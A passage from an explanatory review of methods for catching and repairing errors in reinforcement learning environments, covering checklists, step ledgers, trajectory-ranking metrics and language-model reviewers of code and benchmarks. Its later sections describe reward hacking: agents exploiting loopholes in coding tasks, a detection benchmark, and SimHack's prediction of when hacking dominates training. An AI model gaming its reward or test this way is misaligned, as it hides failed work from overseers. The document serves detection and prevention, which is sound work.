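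Moumni and colleagues ran 56 further simulations to measure the effect of this error. They paired runs that differed only in whether the agent and the breakdowns shared a stream, and in all 28 pairs the two runs had different sequences of breakdowns. But giving the breakdowns their own stream did not detectably change the result of an earlier comparison between two reward functions. With seven seeds per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

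Of the five errors, only the rejection counter clearly changed a reported result. The others changed what the agents learned or the conditions they faced, but their effects on the final results were either unmeasured or too small to detect.

### The eight-item checklist

The researchers turned these errors into eight checks, none of which requires a full set of training runs.

| Check | The code passes if |
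|---|---|
| Separate random numbers | Two agents with the same seed face an identical sequence of environment events |
| Complete switches | Switching off a correction also switches off all its side effects, and the output matches a saved run from before the correction, bit for bit |
| Consistent units | A known raw input gives a reward term within a declared range |
| Events, not steps | A vehicle that stays rejected for many steps raises the counter by exactly 1 |
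| Matching sizes | The length of the state, the size of the network's input and the documented size are equal |
| Same objective | On one fixed transition, every agent's reward has the same active terms, of comparable size |
| Clean baseline | The "off" condition reproduces a known earlier result on a fixed test case |
| Recheck after repairs | Each correction passes its own smoke test before the next full experiment |

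After any correction, the designer repeats the checks from the beginning, because a fix can break something that passed earlier. The check for a shared objective is incomplete, since Moumni and colleagues have not decided how close in size the reward terms must be. The checks on switches and baselines matter mainly to people who compare versions of an environment, while the checks on units, events and sizes are useful to anyone.

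The size check would find the four missing power inputs, but it can miss important errors that appear in both the observation function and the document. If both omit the same variable or include the same leaked answer, the check won't detect the error.

The checklist's later use on a revised version of the same simulator is better evidence that it works than the five original errors, because the checklist was designed around those five. This later use revealed two new errors. One was the wrongly formatted action mask that crashed the program. In the other, the code prevented vehicles from driving off while they were inside the station, so vehicles that had finished charging never left. The stations stayed full through 585 consecutive episode records. The researchers found this second error by comparing the program's bookkeeping with direct measurements from the simulator.

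They also found three errors that the checklist did not cover. In one, a run that should have simulated a single traffic period simulated all three periods. Nobody has yet reported using the checklist on another project's code, so the only independent evidence is two detections.

### A step ledger

Even if the reward and observation functions are correct, the code that connects the environment to the agent can alter rewards, observations or actions. The environment often runs in a separate process or on a different machine from the trainer, the software that collects experience and updates the policy. Tianshou, a reinforcement learning library, once dropped rewards that an agent earned while its opponent moved. PettingZoo, a library for environments with several agents, converted some continuous actions to whole numbers, so 0.7 would become 0.

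In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) tested what they call a step ledger, a method for finding such faults.

1. A piece of code around the environment records each observation it gives, each action it receives, and the reward and ending flags it returns.
2. Another piece of code records what the trainer receives and sends.
3. A program compares the two records step by step.
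4. The first difference identifies the step, the copy of the environment and the field where the fault occurred.

Gou and Lu inserted 21 kinds of fault into four standard simulated control tasks (Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Pusher), plus two more kinds into Hopper. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, with the previous step's value or with a value from another copy of the environment. Others rounded values, restricted actions to half their range, skipped steps, added false episode endings, or removed or mislabelled real ones. Each fault changed a single value, 1% of the values it could reach or all of them. They repeated every test with three random seeds.

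Gou and Lu kept a ledger on three of the tasks, all but HalfCheetah. It detected and located the fault in all 585 runs that had one, and raised no false alarms in the 81 runs without one. On Pendulum it added a median of 3% to the training time. It also worked when the environment ran on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation. Gou and Lu define a fault as a difference between what the two sides sent and received, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The experiment mainly shows that the comparison works in practice and adds little overhead.

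Learning curves were much worse for finding faults. Gou and Lu flagged a run if its return rose by less than a set amount during training, which was 500 on Pendulum. This test flagged no more than one run in ten when a fault affected at most 10% of values, and between 33% and 48%, depending on the task, when every value was wrong. They also compared each run's final return with those of ten fault-free runs. This comparison flagged at most 21% of the faulty runs unless every value was wrong.

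Part of the reason is that results vary widely even without faults. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw similar variation when they fine-tuned a language model on written examples. Changing only the random seed moved its score by 7.7 points, more than any change they made to the data or the training recipe.

The curves may also have looked normal because most of the faults did little harm to the final policy. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both tests of the curve, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below those from fault-free runs on a clean environment. But the four tasks are fairly simple and give frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu warn that the result may not hold for tasks with rare rewards, long tasks or real robots.

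The ledger can't find errors inside the environment. If the delivery robot's reward function tests the old state, both records contain the same wrong reward. The ledger also missed two faults that the researchers placed in the trainer's log of episode returns. A separate count of episodes and rewards, kept beside the environment, found both.

A ledger needs the environment and the trainer to run together, so it isn't strictly a check before training. A short trial run is enough to find a fault that affects every step, but one that changes one value in a hundred thousand will probably appear only if the ledger stays on throughout training.

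### Searching for a solution

When an agent fails, the designer may not know whether the task could be solved at all. Differential testing, which runs the same input through two systems and compares the results, can help determine this. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that compares an agent with a search program. AIProbe generates thousands of varied layouts and tasks. The search program tries sequences of actions in the simulator until it reaches the goal safely or has no more sequences to try. If it succeeds where the agent fails, AIProbe reports an agent error. If no safe solution exists, AIProbe reports an environment error.

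These labels can mislead. Mehta and colleagues use "environment error" only for a task that nobody can complete. They count faulty reward functions and missing observations as agent errors because these produce a bad policy. The tool does not identify which of the two caused the failure.

In a grid with lava, about 6,800 of 10,000 generated tasks had no safe route to the goal. An agent with a correct model completed all the others. When the researchers removed either the lava from the agent's state or the penalty for stepping into it, the agent failed about 2,100 of those tasks. With three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks, failures rose from about 98 to about 3,400 without a collision penalty, and to about 4,700 when the agents could not observe each other's positions.

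In an aircraft collision experiment, the original agent failed about 263 tasks, while versions with deliberate defects in the reward, the observations or both failed 96 to 125. The defective agents flew faster and so avoided some collisions. A low failure count is therefore weak evidence that the reward and observation functions are correct.

Unlike the comparison, the search doesn't need a trained agent, so a designer can use it before training to check that the task is possible. The delivery robot has at most 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250 combinations of robot position, parcel position and carrying status. A program can search all of them almost instantly, and it would find no solution if the mask never allowed "put down".

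Larger tasks are harder to search. In Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, so it could not determine whether they were possible. The method also requires a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Mehta and colleagues could not use it to explain failures on a simulated walking robot because small rounding differences made the physics unpredictable.

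### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The code can also do exactly what the designer wrote and still reward the wrong thing. Testing for this requires some evidence of what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank some trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in an episode. The reward function ranks the same trajectories by their returns, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

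σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

This example compares four trajectories of the delivery robot, with the parcel again two cells from the start and γ = 0.99. The designer prefers a quick delivery to a slow one and considers the two failures equally bad.

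| Trajectory | Designer's rank | Return | Return without the pickup bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers in 10 steps | 1 | 9.16 | 8.18 |
| Delivers in 20 steps | 2 | 7.42 | 6.44 |
| Wanders for 50 steps | 3 (tied) | −3.95 | −3.95 |
| Picks up and puts down until step 50 | 3 (tied) | 14.90 | −3.95 |

There are six pairs. The original reward function agrees with the designer on three. It disagrees on two, because it puts the repeated pickups above both deliveries. The designer ties the last pair and the reward function doesn't. The coefficient is

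(3 − 2) / √(5 × 6) ≈ 0.18.

Without the pickup bonus, all five of the designer's preferences match and both rankings tie the two failures, so the coefficient rises to 1.

The score depends heavily on the choice of trajectories. Without the trajectory in which the robot keeps picking up its parcel, the original function would also have scored 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show very different behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the small task with food and water that Booth and colleagues used, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those based on 1,200.

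The coefficient can also be high despite a serious disagreement, because every pair counts equally. In an example from the paper, a completed drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks this dangerous driver above a parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher but agree with the other five comparisons among these four cases, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

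However, the coefficient correctly stays the same under some harmless changes to the reward. These include multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and potential-based shaping if the trajectories in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states.

### Does the coefficient help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the food and water task. Each participant studied an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Participants chose the function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranking, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort with the added information.

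In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, which is harder than choosing between two finished reward functions. All of them could compare returns on 15 pairs of trajectories with an expert's preferences, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' reward functions landed on the target in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were small and the standard errors were about 20 percentage points. The coefficient didn't save much work, since participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

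The main objection is that people's stated preferences may be wrong. Someone who watches short clips may prefer a robot that moves smoothly and not notice that it damages parcels. The coefficient would then be higher for a reward function that copies the mistake, as Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments did not test this. The "expert" ranking in the food and water study came from the task's own measure of success, and one of the researchers supplied the preferences for the lunar lander.

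The later paper also trains reward functions directly on preferences, and it partly answers the objection. In an idealised version of the method, random mistakes don't change which reward function is best, as long as each preference is more likely to be right than wrong. This doesn't hold when a person consistently prefers the wrong thing.

### Which errors each check can find

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
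|---|---|---|
| Assertions and smoke tests | Crashes, wrong formats, impossible values | Wrong values that look normal |
| Scripted policies | Bonuses that are never paid, missing actions, loopholes and leaks that the designer suspects | Behaviour that nobody scripted |
| Reward test suite | Wrong calculations, verifiers that accept known wrong answers | Inputs that never arrive in training |
| Charging checklist | Double normalisation, repeated counting, undelivered inputs, unfair comparisons | Leaks and omissions that the documentation repeats |
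| Step ledger | Values changed, delayed or lost between environment and trainer | Errors inside the environment |
| Search for a solution | Impossible tasks, masks that block success | Wrong rewards and leaks |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Wrong weights, missing reward terms, loopholes shown in the ranked examples | Observation and action errors, behaviour outside the examples |

Observation errors are the hardest to find with these checks. A search program may still solve a task when a variable is missing from the agent's observations, because it can try actions without using them. A leak raises the agent's score without changing the reward for any trajectory, so the coefficient stays the same. The designer can catch more of these errors by listing what the deployed agent can observe and when each value becomes available. A program can then compare that list with what the observation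 function returns.

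## Can a language model find the errors by reading the environment?

A language model can compare the code with a written description of the task and find where they disagree, which ordinary software tests can't do. Nobody appears to have directly measured how well this works for reinforcement learning. Researchers could do so by planting errors in reward, observation and action functions, then counting how many a model finds and correctly repairs before training. The available evidence comes from related tasks, such as finding bugs in ordinary programs, generated websites and agent benchmarks.

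### What the reviewer needs and what it should return

To review the delivery robot's environment, a model needs the code, a description of the task and a list of what the robot can sense when deployed. Without that list, it can't judge whether the two-cell limit on the robot's view is an error.

For each error, the model should return a location, an explanation and evidence that someone else can check. If the reward function tests `delivered(old)`, a useful report would be:

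- **Location:** the line in the reward function that pays 10 for a delivery.
- **Error:** the line tests the state before the action, so the robot never receives the 10.
- **Evidence:** the scripted ten-step delivery should earn 10 in total but earns 0.

A model's report should count as correct only if it identifies both the location and the cause of the error. A model might flag the same faulty function but give the wrong cause, such as a step penalty that is too small. Anyone who acted on that report would change the wrong line.

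Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. The false alarm rate is the share of correct functions that the reviewer flags. Measuring this rate requires functions known to be correct, so a test must include some environments without errors.

### Twenty functions, two of them faulty

Suppose a project has 20 functions and 2 of them are faulty. A reviewer finds 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of correct functions. On average it reports

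0.9 × 2 = 1.8 real errors and 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 false ones.

Its precision is 50%. If it automatically edited every function it flagged, half of its edits would touch correct code.

Precision depends heavily on how many functions are faulty to begin with:

| Faulty functions out of 20 | Recall | False alarm rate | Real errors reported | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
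| 2 | 100% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 53% |
| 2 | 90% | 2% | 1.8 | 0.36 | 83% |
| 8 | 90% | 10% | 7.2 | 1.2 | 86% |
| 0 | – | 10% | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |

When a project has only two faulty functions, finding both barely improves precision, but cutting the false alarm rate to 2% raises it to 83%. The same reviewer scores much better on a project with eight faulty functions, so a test set full of errors overstates how well it would do on carefully written projects. If its false alarms are independent, it will flag at least one function in 88% of projects that contain no errors.

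When a person checks each report, a false alarm only wastes some of their time. A false alarm does more harm when the model edits the code itself, because an unneeded edit can introduce an error.

### Planted bugs in other code

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how to build a test with planted errors, although its programs are ordinary short Python functions rather than reinforcement learning environments. The paper takes correct solutions to programming problems and changes each in one place, for instance by swapping a comparison or shifting a range by one. It keeps a changed program only if it fails at least one hidden test that the original passed. This produced 7,358 bugs, each with a known location and a correct version for comparison.

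Before any training on the task, a small coding model with 3 billion parameters correctly identified 62% of the buggy programs and 71% of the correct ones, so it wrongly flagged 29% of the correct programs. If half of the programs are buggy, 68% of its bug reports would be right (its precision). In the project with 2 faulty functions out of 20, the same rates would produce about 1.2 real reports and 5.2 false ones, for a precision of 19%. The model also had to support its claims with an input on which the program fails, and only 61% of these inputs were valid. After fine-tuning on a mixture of buggy and correct programs, it identified 66% of the buggy programs and 80% of the correct ones.

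These results show why the two rates have to be reported separately. Few people would choose such a small model to review an environment, so the results don't indicate what a leading model would achieve.

In 2023, Auto MC-Reward, a system for training agents in the video game Minecraft, used one language model to write a reward function and another, called the critic, to check it for contradictions and for errors of syntax and meaning. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) tested a similar critic on one planted error, a collision penalty whose sign had been reversed so that collisions earned reward. The critic compared each part of the reward function with its requirement and found the mistake. A baseline modelled on Eureka, an earlier system for writing reward functions, changed only the weights, even when the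 prompt said that the code contained errors.

This is the closest published example to a direct test, but it involves only one error, and a fairly easy one to find. A penalty that increases the reward contradicts its purpose, so the error can be found by reading the code. The researchers did not report how often the critic flagged correct reward functions as wrong.

Planting bugs can also show when a model makes unneeded edits. *BuggyMLE* (2026) inserts bugs into machine-learning projects and asks agents to repair them. In one project, the only planted bug was random noise in the final test predictions, which left the validation scores unchanged. A model trained on such repairs removed the noise by its sixth turn. It also changed how the code scaled gradients, which was unnecessary but did no harm in this case.

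### Errors in generated websites

The most detailed figures for an environment reviewer come from websites built to train agents that click and type. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites for purposes such as shopping and banking, each with 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. The displayed page is the agent's observation, the buttons and the code behind them form the action function, and a completion condition for each task determines the main reward.

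One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse was priced at $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the screen without adding anything to the cart in the database. Each page looked reasonable, but no agent could have completed the task, because the completion condition required an order marked as placed and no button could mark one.

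Before any repairs, the websites had an average of 12.4 detected defects, and only 48.6% of tasks could be completed. To measure how well different reviewers found the defects, the researchers manually checked 80 unrepaired websites and labelled 1,286 defects. They compared five reviewers:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Successful repairs | Unneeded repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 96.1% | 39.4% | 71.8% | 1.2% |
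| One GPT-4 reviewer | 78.4% | 66.7% | 74.3% | 8.9% |
| Majority vote of five GPT-4 reviews | 83.1% | 73.6% | 80.2% | 6.1% |
| AutoGen, a general system of cooperating models | 86.7% | 79.5% | 84.6% | 4.8% |
| Full method | 91.5% | 87.2% | 90.8% | 2.7% |

A repair succeeds if it removes the defect without creating another critical one. A repair is unneeded if the manual check found the report behind it to be wrong.

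In counts, the fixed rules found about 507 of the 1,286 defects and made about 21 false reports. The single GPT-4 reviewer found about 858 defects, roughly 350 more, but made about 236 false reports, 11 times as many.

The rules test exact conditions, such as whether a link leads to an existing page or a database field has the right type. When a condition fails, something is almost certainly wrong. But a rule that checks types will accept either $24.99 or $34.99 as a price, and many defects are only apparent from what a page is supposed to do. A language model can judge whether a page does what it should, but it could also raise false alarms about things that are unusual yet correct, such as the delivery robot's limited view.

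Every reviewer has a lower share of unneeded repairs than of false reports. One likely reason is that the researchers measured repairs only for accepted reports. The full method accepts a report if its confidence or severity is high enough.

The full method combines fixed rules with four GPT-4 reviewers, which check page structure, content, consistency between pages and whether the tasks can be completed. When one reviewer finds a defect, it can trigger a check of the consequences by another. For example, a missing page leads to a recheck of the tasks that need it. The method then repairs defects in order of importance and dependence, and rechecks the affected parts.

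Heavier use of GPT-4 does not explain all of the improvement. A reduced version of the full method used about as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the single reviewer, but it made 87.4% of tasks completable, compared with 70.4% for the single reviewer.

Zhang and colleagues give results by category only for the full method:

| Category | Example | Precision | Recall | Successful repairs |
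|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A page refers to a database field that doesn't exist | 97.4% | 93.1% | 96.5% |
| Structural | A required part of a page is missing | 91.2% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Semantic | A price field contains placeholder text | 88.6% | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| Consistency | Two pages show different prices for one product | 90.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| Feasibility | A task requires a button that isn't there | 87.8% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
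| State change | A button has the wrong rules for updating the database | 92.3% | 88.9% | 93.4% |

High recall is especially valuable for feasibility defects. In a separate experiment, the researchers put defects back into repaired websites and trained agents on those sites. Feasibility defects reduced the agents' success the most, although they were less common than semantic defects in the original websites. The experiment measured how much the defects harmed training and did not test whether a model could find them.

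These results probably don't carry over directly to environments that people write by hand, because a language model generated the websites and they contained about 16 labelled defects each. If a more careful designer made a tenth as many errors, and each reviewer kept the same recall and made the same number of false reports per website, precision would fall to about 71% for the fixed rules, 27% for the single GPT-4 reviewer and 52% for the full method. The number of false reports might change too, but the high precision in the table depends partly on how many errors there were to find.

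GPT-4 is also much older than the models in use in 2026, so the single reviewer's score may understate what one model can do now. The researchers labelled the defects themselves and didn't report how often each reviewer flagged a website without defects.

### Auditing benchmarks

Benchmarks that test language model agents have much the same parts as the environments that train them. A task usually has instructions, a reference solution, a verifier and a computer system the agent works in. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard, a tool that gives all four to a language model and asks it to find inconsistencies between them.

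The model works out what the task requires, then compares the reference solution, the verifier, the instructions and the computer setup with those requirements, and then merges duplicate findings. Each finding must cite a file, line numbers and a piece of code, and must recommend a change. Under the prompt's rules, a finding is a warning if the model can't show that the problem affects scores. The model gives each finding a confidence between 0 and 1 and leaves out any below 0.3.

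In one confirmed error, the instructions named a data file recorded at 1,000 samples per second, while the reference solution read a different file recorded at 100. In another, the instructions required chemical structures written in a text code, but the verifier checked for drug names. Human reviewers had missed both errors in several rounds of review. The instructions, solution and verifier each look correct alone, so a reviewer has to compare the instructions with the other two to find such errors.

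Tu and colleagues tested five models on ScienceAgentBench, a collection of 102 data-analysis tasks. Their audits found 12 defects that the tasks' creators confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6 exactly identified 10 of these, and the other four models each identified 7. These counts don't measure true recall, because the list of 12 came from the same auditing project and may omit defects that all the models missed.

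Showing the models a program that an agent had written for the task often helped. GPT-5.4 found 10 defects instead of 7, and Opus 4.6 found 11 instead of 10. A real attempt can reveal an assumption in the verifier that isn't obvious from the instructions. Even with this help, only Opus 4.6 found a case of contaminated test data, a type of information leak.

The second test is better evidence because human experts had independently reviewed the tasks. The experts revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench collection, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. Each of the five models identified between 8 and 13 of the issues exactly. Combined, their findings covered 20 issues, or 83.3%, which is the paper's headline figure.

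Combining every model's findings also combines their false alarms. The five models made 383 reports about the 50 tasks, including duplicates. If a designer accepted only issues that at least three models identified, the number found would drop from 20 to 11. All five audits together took less than 12 minutes and cost under $15.

Precision is harder to determine because a finding that doesn't match an expert's revision may still be a real defect. Tu and colleagues therefore call the share of findings that match "finding alignment". On the revised tasks, 38.7% of Opus 4.6's findings matched exactly, and 67.7% matched at least partly. In one task, the reference solution silently removed two samples from the data. All five models reported this plausible defect, but it counted as a mismatch because the experts had not listed it.

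The researchers also sorted the 272 findings that matched no revision. They considered 24 to be strong signs of an inconsistency, and removing duplicates left five groups. The rest included scoring warnings, debatable scientific choices and minor requests for clarification. Many might be reasonable comments, but a system that edited the environment in response to each one would make many unnecessary changes.

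The 33 tasks that the experts did not revise can't provide a false alarm rate either, because they may contain errors that the experts missed. Of the 24 issues, 21 were incomplete instructions and only three were errors in the reference solution's logic, so the results are better evidence about finding missing requirements than about finding wrong calculations.

### When a model decides what to check

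Some systems save time by reviewing only the parts a model is unsure about. This works only if the model's confidence drops when it makes a mistake. Tu and colleagues warn that their confidence scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of a real defect.

In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) used confidence this way in a system that designs robot learning tasks. Working in sequence, separate language model agents choose the objective, variables, constraints and other parts of the task, and each rates its confidence in its work. If the rating is below a threshold, another agent checks the work against a list and describes what to correct.

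The researchers examined 50 attempts to design a walking task for a humanoid robot. These included 350 opportunities for a check, and low confidence triggered a check at 60 of them. In those 60 checks, the agents' work violated 204 of 420 checklist items before correction. The agents fixed 130 of these violations and left 74, but also broke 30 items that had been correct. Nobody labelled the other 290 pieces of work, so it is unknown how many errors the agents made when they were confident.

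Je-Gal and colleagues also manually inspected faulty designs from general coding agents. In one design for a four-legged robot, the observation gave velocity relative to the robot's body, but the reward was for moving in a fixed direction in the world. The design did not specify how to convert one to the other. If the program used the body-relative velocity directly, the robot could turn sideways, walk in the wrong direction and still earn the reward. A reviewer can find this problem by comparing the observation and reward functions, even if each looks correct separately.

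Other examples are more debatable. One design multiplied the reward for forward speed by measures of how upright the robot was and whether it faced the right way, so the robot earned little for its first clumsy movements. Under the researchers' criteria, this reward is a failure, but a designer who cares a lot about balance might choose it deliberately. A model that reports the design as an error improves its recall if the test labels it an error, but raises a false alarm if the test labels it correct. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless they agree on what counts as an error.

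### Reading attempts instead of code

A model can also look for reward hacking in records of what an agent did. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with 517 records of agents working on programming tasks. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the reward hacks when it judged each record separately and 63% when it could compare several. Comparing records presumably makes unusual behaviour easier to notice.

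Reading an agent's records differs from reviewing the environment, because the records can show an error only after the agent has exploited it. A record of a hack can still help a designer find the faulty code. Auditors can also confirm a suspected loophole by running an attempt against the verifier instead of relying on a model's judgement, as in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026).

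### Predicting when reward hacking will appear

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of reward hacking in a planned training run without carrying out the run. It defines the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts involve hacking.

The share of hacking before training is not enough to predict the onset. Suppose one model starts by hacking in 2% of attempts, and its odds of hacking double at every step. The odds begin at 1 to 49, so hacking passes half of attempts at step 6. If a second model starts at 4% but its odds grow by only 50% per step, it passes half at step 8. The second model hacks twice as often at the start but reaches the onset later. In real training, the rate of growth depends partly on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task.

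SimHack estimates these dynamics from a few earlier runs in the same environment:

1. For each task, the simulator stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, involve hacking or do neither.
2. It draws a batch of simulated attempts using these probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities according to patterns learned from the earlier runs, including how an outcome on one task affects behaviour on others.
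4. It repeats the process many times to obtain a range of possible onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They used it to predict the onset for eight training plans with a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared the predictions with real runs. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the plans was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because runs of the same plan vary considerably.

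The predictions can help a designer choose a safer training plan. With some changes to the selection and order of tasks, training ran 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant.

But the simulator doesn't locate the error that makes hacking possible. The experiments used two loopholes the researchers already knew about, and a detector had to label the hacking in earlier runs before the simulator could learn from them. Runs that exploit a loophole the detector doesn't recognise would be counted as correct attempts or ordinary failures. The method is useful to a designer who knows about a loophole but can't easily close it, for example because the environment is too complicated. A designer who wants to know whether the reward function tests the wrong state still has to look for the faulty line some other way.

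## Can a language model repair the errors, and how do its repairs fail?

Language models can repair some faulty reward functions, especially when given information about how an agent trained on those functions behaves. Most of the published evidence concerns functions that the model itself had written, and the results vary a lot from run to run.

### The steps of a repair

To repair an error, the model must first diagnose it by finding the faulty code and explaining how it causes the problem. It must then propose a change and work out which behaviour would earn the agent the highest return under the new code.

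The delivery robot's reward function tests `delivered(old)`, but no step begins in a delivered state, so the robot never earns the reward for delivering. Testing `delivered(new)` instead correctly repairs this error, and the robot then earns 10 for a delivery. However, it can still earn more by picking up the parcel repeatedly, so the best policy still isn't to deliver promptly.

A wrong repair leaves the error in place, alters the intended objective, adds a new error or damages correct code. The table gives an example of each main kind. The program would still run after any of these changes.

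| Wrong repair | Original situation | The model's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The robot never earns its 10 because the code tests the old state | Raises the delivery reward to 100 | The robot never earns the 100 either |
| Treating a symptom | The robot paces because each move closer earns 1 | Subtracts 0.1 on every step | Pacing still earns more than delivering |
| Changing the objective | The same pacing robot | Subtracts 0.4 on every step | The robot delivers, but takes a shortcut that breaks parcels |
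| Adding a loophole | The robot repeats pickups to collect the bonus | Replaces the bonus with 0.5 for each step spent carrying | The robot carries the parcel forever |
| Editing correct code | The robot's view is limited to match its short-range sensor | Shows the parcel at any distance | The robot does better in training and worse in use |

The bonus for carrying removes the reason to put the parcel down and pick it up again. But after step penalties, carrying the parcel forever returns 40, while delivering it from six moves away returns about 12.

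Edits to correct code are not just a theoretical risk, as the unneeded repairs to generated websites showed.

### A step penalty that doesn't stop the loop

Designers often add a small penalty per step to discourage wasted time, so a model might well suggest one for the pacing robot. The robot starts five squares from the door, already holding the parcel. Without a penalty, pacing forever gives a return of 50.25, while delivering the parcel gives 14.51.

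Let c be the new penalty. Delivery takes five steps, so its return becomes

14.51 − c(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≈ 14.51 − 4.90c.

The pacing robot pays the penalty forever, so its return becomes

50.25 − c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 50.25 − 100c.

At c = 0.1, delivery returns 14.02 and pacing returns 40.25. The penalty costs the pacing robot about 20 times as much as the delivering one, but pacing is still far better. The two returns are equal when

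c = (50.25 − 14.51) / (100 − 4.90) ≈ 0.38.

At a penalty of c = 0.38, the robot can still get a higher return by looping than by delivering. It can walk to the last square before the door and step back and forth there, which earns its first four bonuses without interruption. This loop returns 51.73 − 100c, or 13.73 at this penalty, compared with 12.64 for delivery. Delivery beats every loop only if the penalty is above about 0.391, so a language model that compared delivery with the original loop alone would choose a penalty slightly too small.

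The threshold also depends on the discount factor γ. It is about 0.49 at γ = 0.999, so a penalty of 0.4 that worked at a lower γ would be too small at that value.

A larger step penalty also makes the robot accept more damage to save time. The earlier shortcut saves 15 steps but breaks one parcel in five. If each breakage subtracts 10 from the reward, the shortcut loses 2 on average to breakages. At a penalty of 0.1 per step, it saves only 1.5 in step penalties, so the robot avoids it. At 0.4, it saves 6, so the robot takes it. A designer who checked only whether the robot had stopped pacing would think the repair had worked.

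Potential-based shaping is a better repair, because it makes delivery the best policy without any penalty to tune.

### Repairs guided by error messages

When a program crashes, a model can start its repair from the error message. Je-Gal and colleagues tested how well this works when a model has to write a complete training environment from a task description. They made ten attempts at each of five simulated robot tasks. When GPT-5.2 wrote the code in one pass, none of its environments ran. The researchers then let it read the error messages and revise its code up to five times. They also tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

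| Task | GPT-5.2: environments that ran | GPT-5.2: successful policies | Claude Code: environments that ran | Claude Code: successful policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Walking on four legs | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Humanoid walking | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Reaching a target position | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Lifting an object | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

On the lifting task, GPT-5.2 produced no working environments without error messages and nine with them, but no agent learned to lift the object. Je-Gal and colleagues' own system, which designs the parts of the task in a fixed order and checks some of them before writing code, produced four successful policies for lifting and nine for reaching.

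One humanoid design that ran but failed penalised the robot when its body dropped below 1.10 metres or when any part except a foot made contact with a force above 1 newton. It ended the episode if the body dropped below 0.85 metres or the contact force exceeded 10 newtons. A robot that stumbled and caught itself with its hand could therefore end the episode, so it had little chance to learn how to recover.

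In one lifting design, the arm earned nothing for raising the object until a yes-or-no test indicated that the gripper was holding it. Several others ended the episode if the object was below a fixed height, such as 0.25 or 0.32, that was not set relative to the table. If the object starts at 0.30, a threshold of 0.32 ends every episode immediately.

The four-legged design that mixed up coordinate frames can also run without an error message. A correct repair calculates progress in the intended direction from both components of the robot's velocity in its own frame and its heading θ:

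progress = v_x cos θ − v_y sin θ.

A model shown only that a robot walks sideways might add a bonus for facing forwards instead of fixing the underlying error. The robot would still earn the wrong reward whenever it turned.

Because these errors involve more than one function, correcting one part can break another. Je-Gal and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let α be the probability that a round of correction fixes a faulty part, and β the probability that it breaks a correct one. If both stay constant, the share of faulty parts eventually settles at

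β / (α + β).

In the humanoid experiment, one round of correction fixed about 64% of the violated checklist items (α ≈ 0.64) and broke about 14% of the satisfied ones (β ≈ 0.14). This reduced the share of violated items from 49% to 25%, but at the same rates, further rounds would never bring it below about 18%. The rates would probably change, because the errors that survive the first round may be harder to fix.

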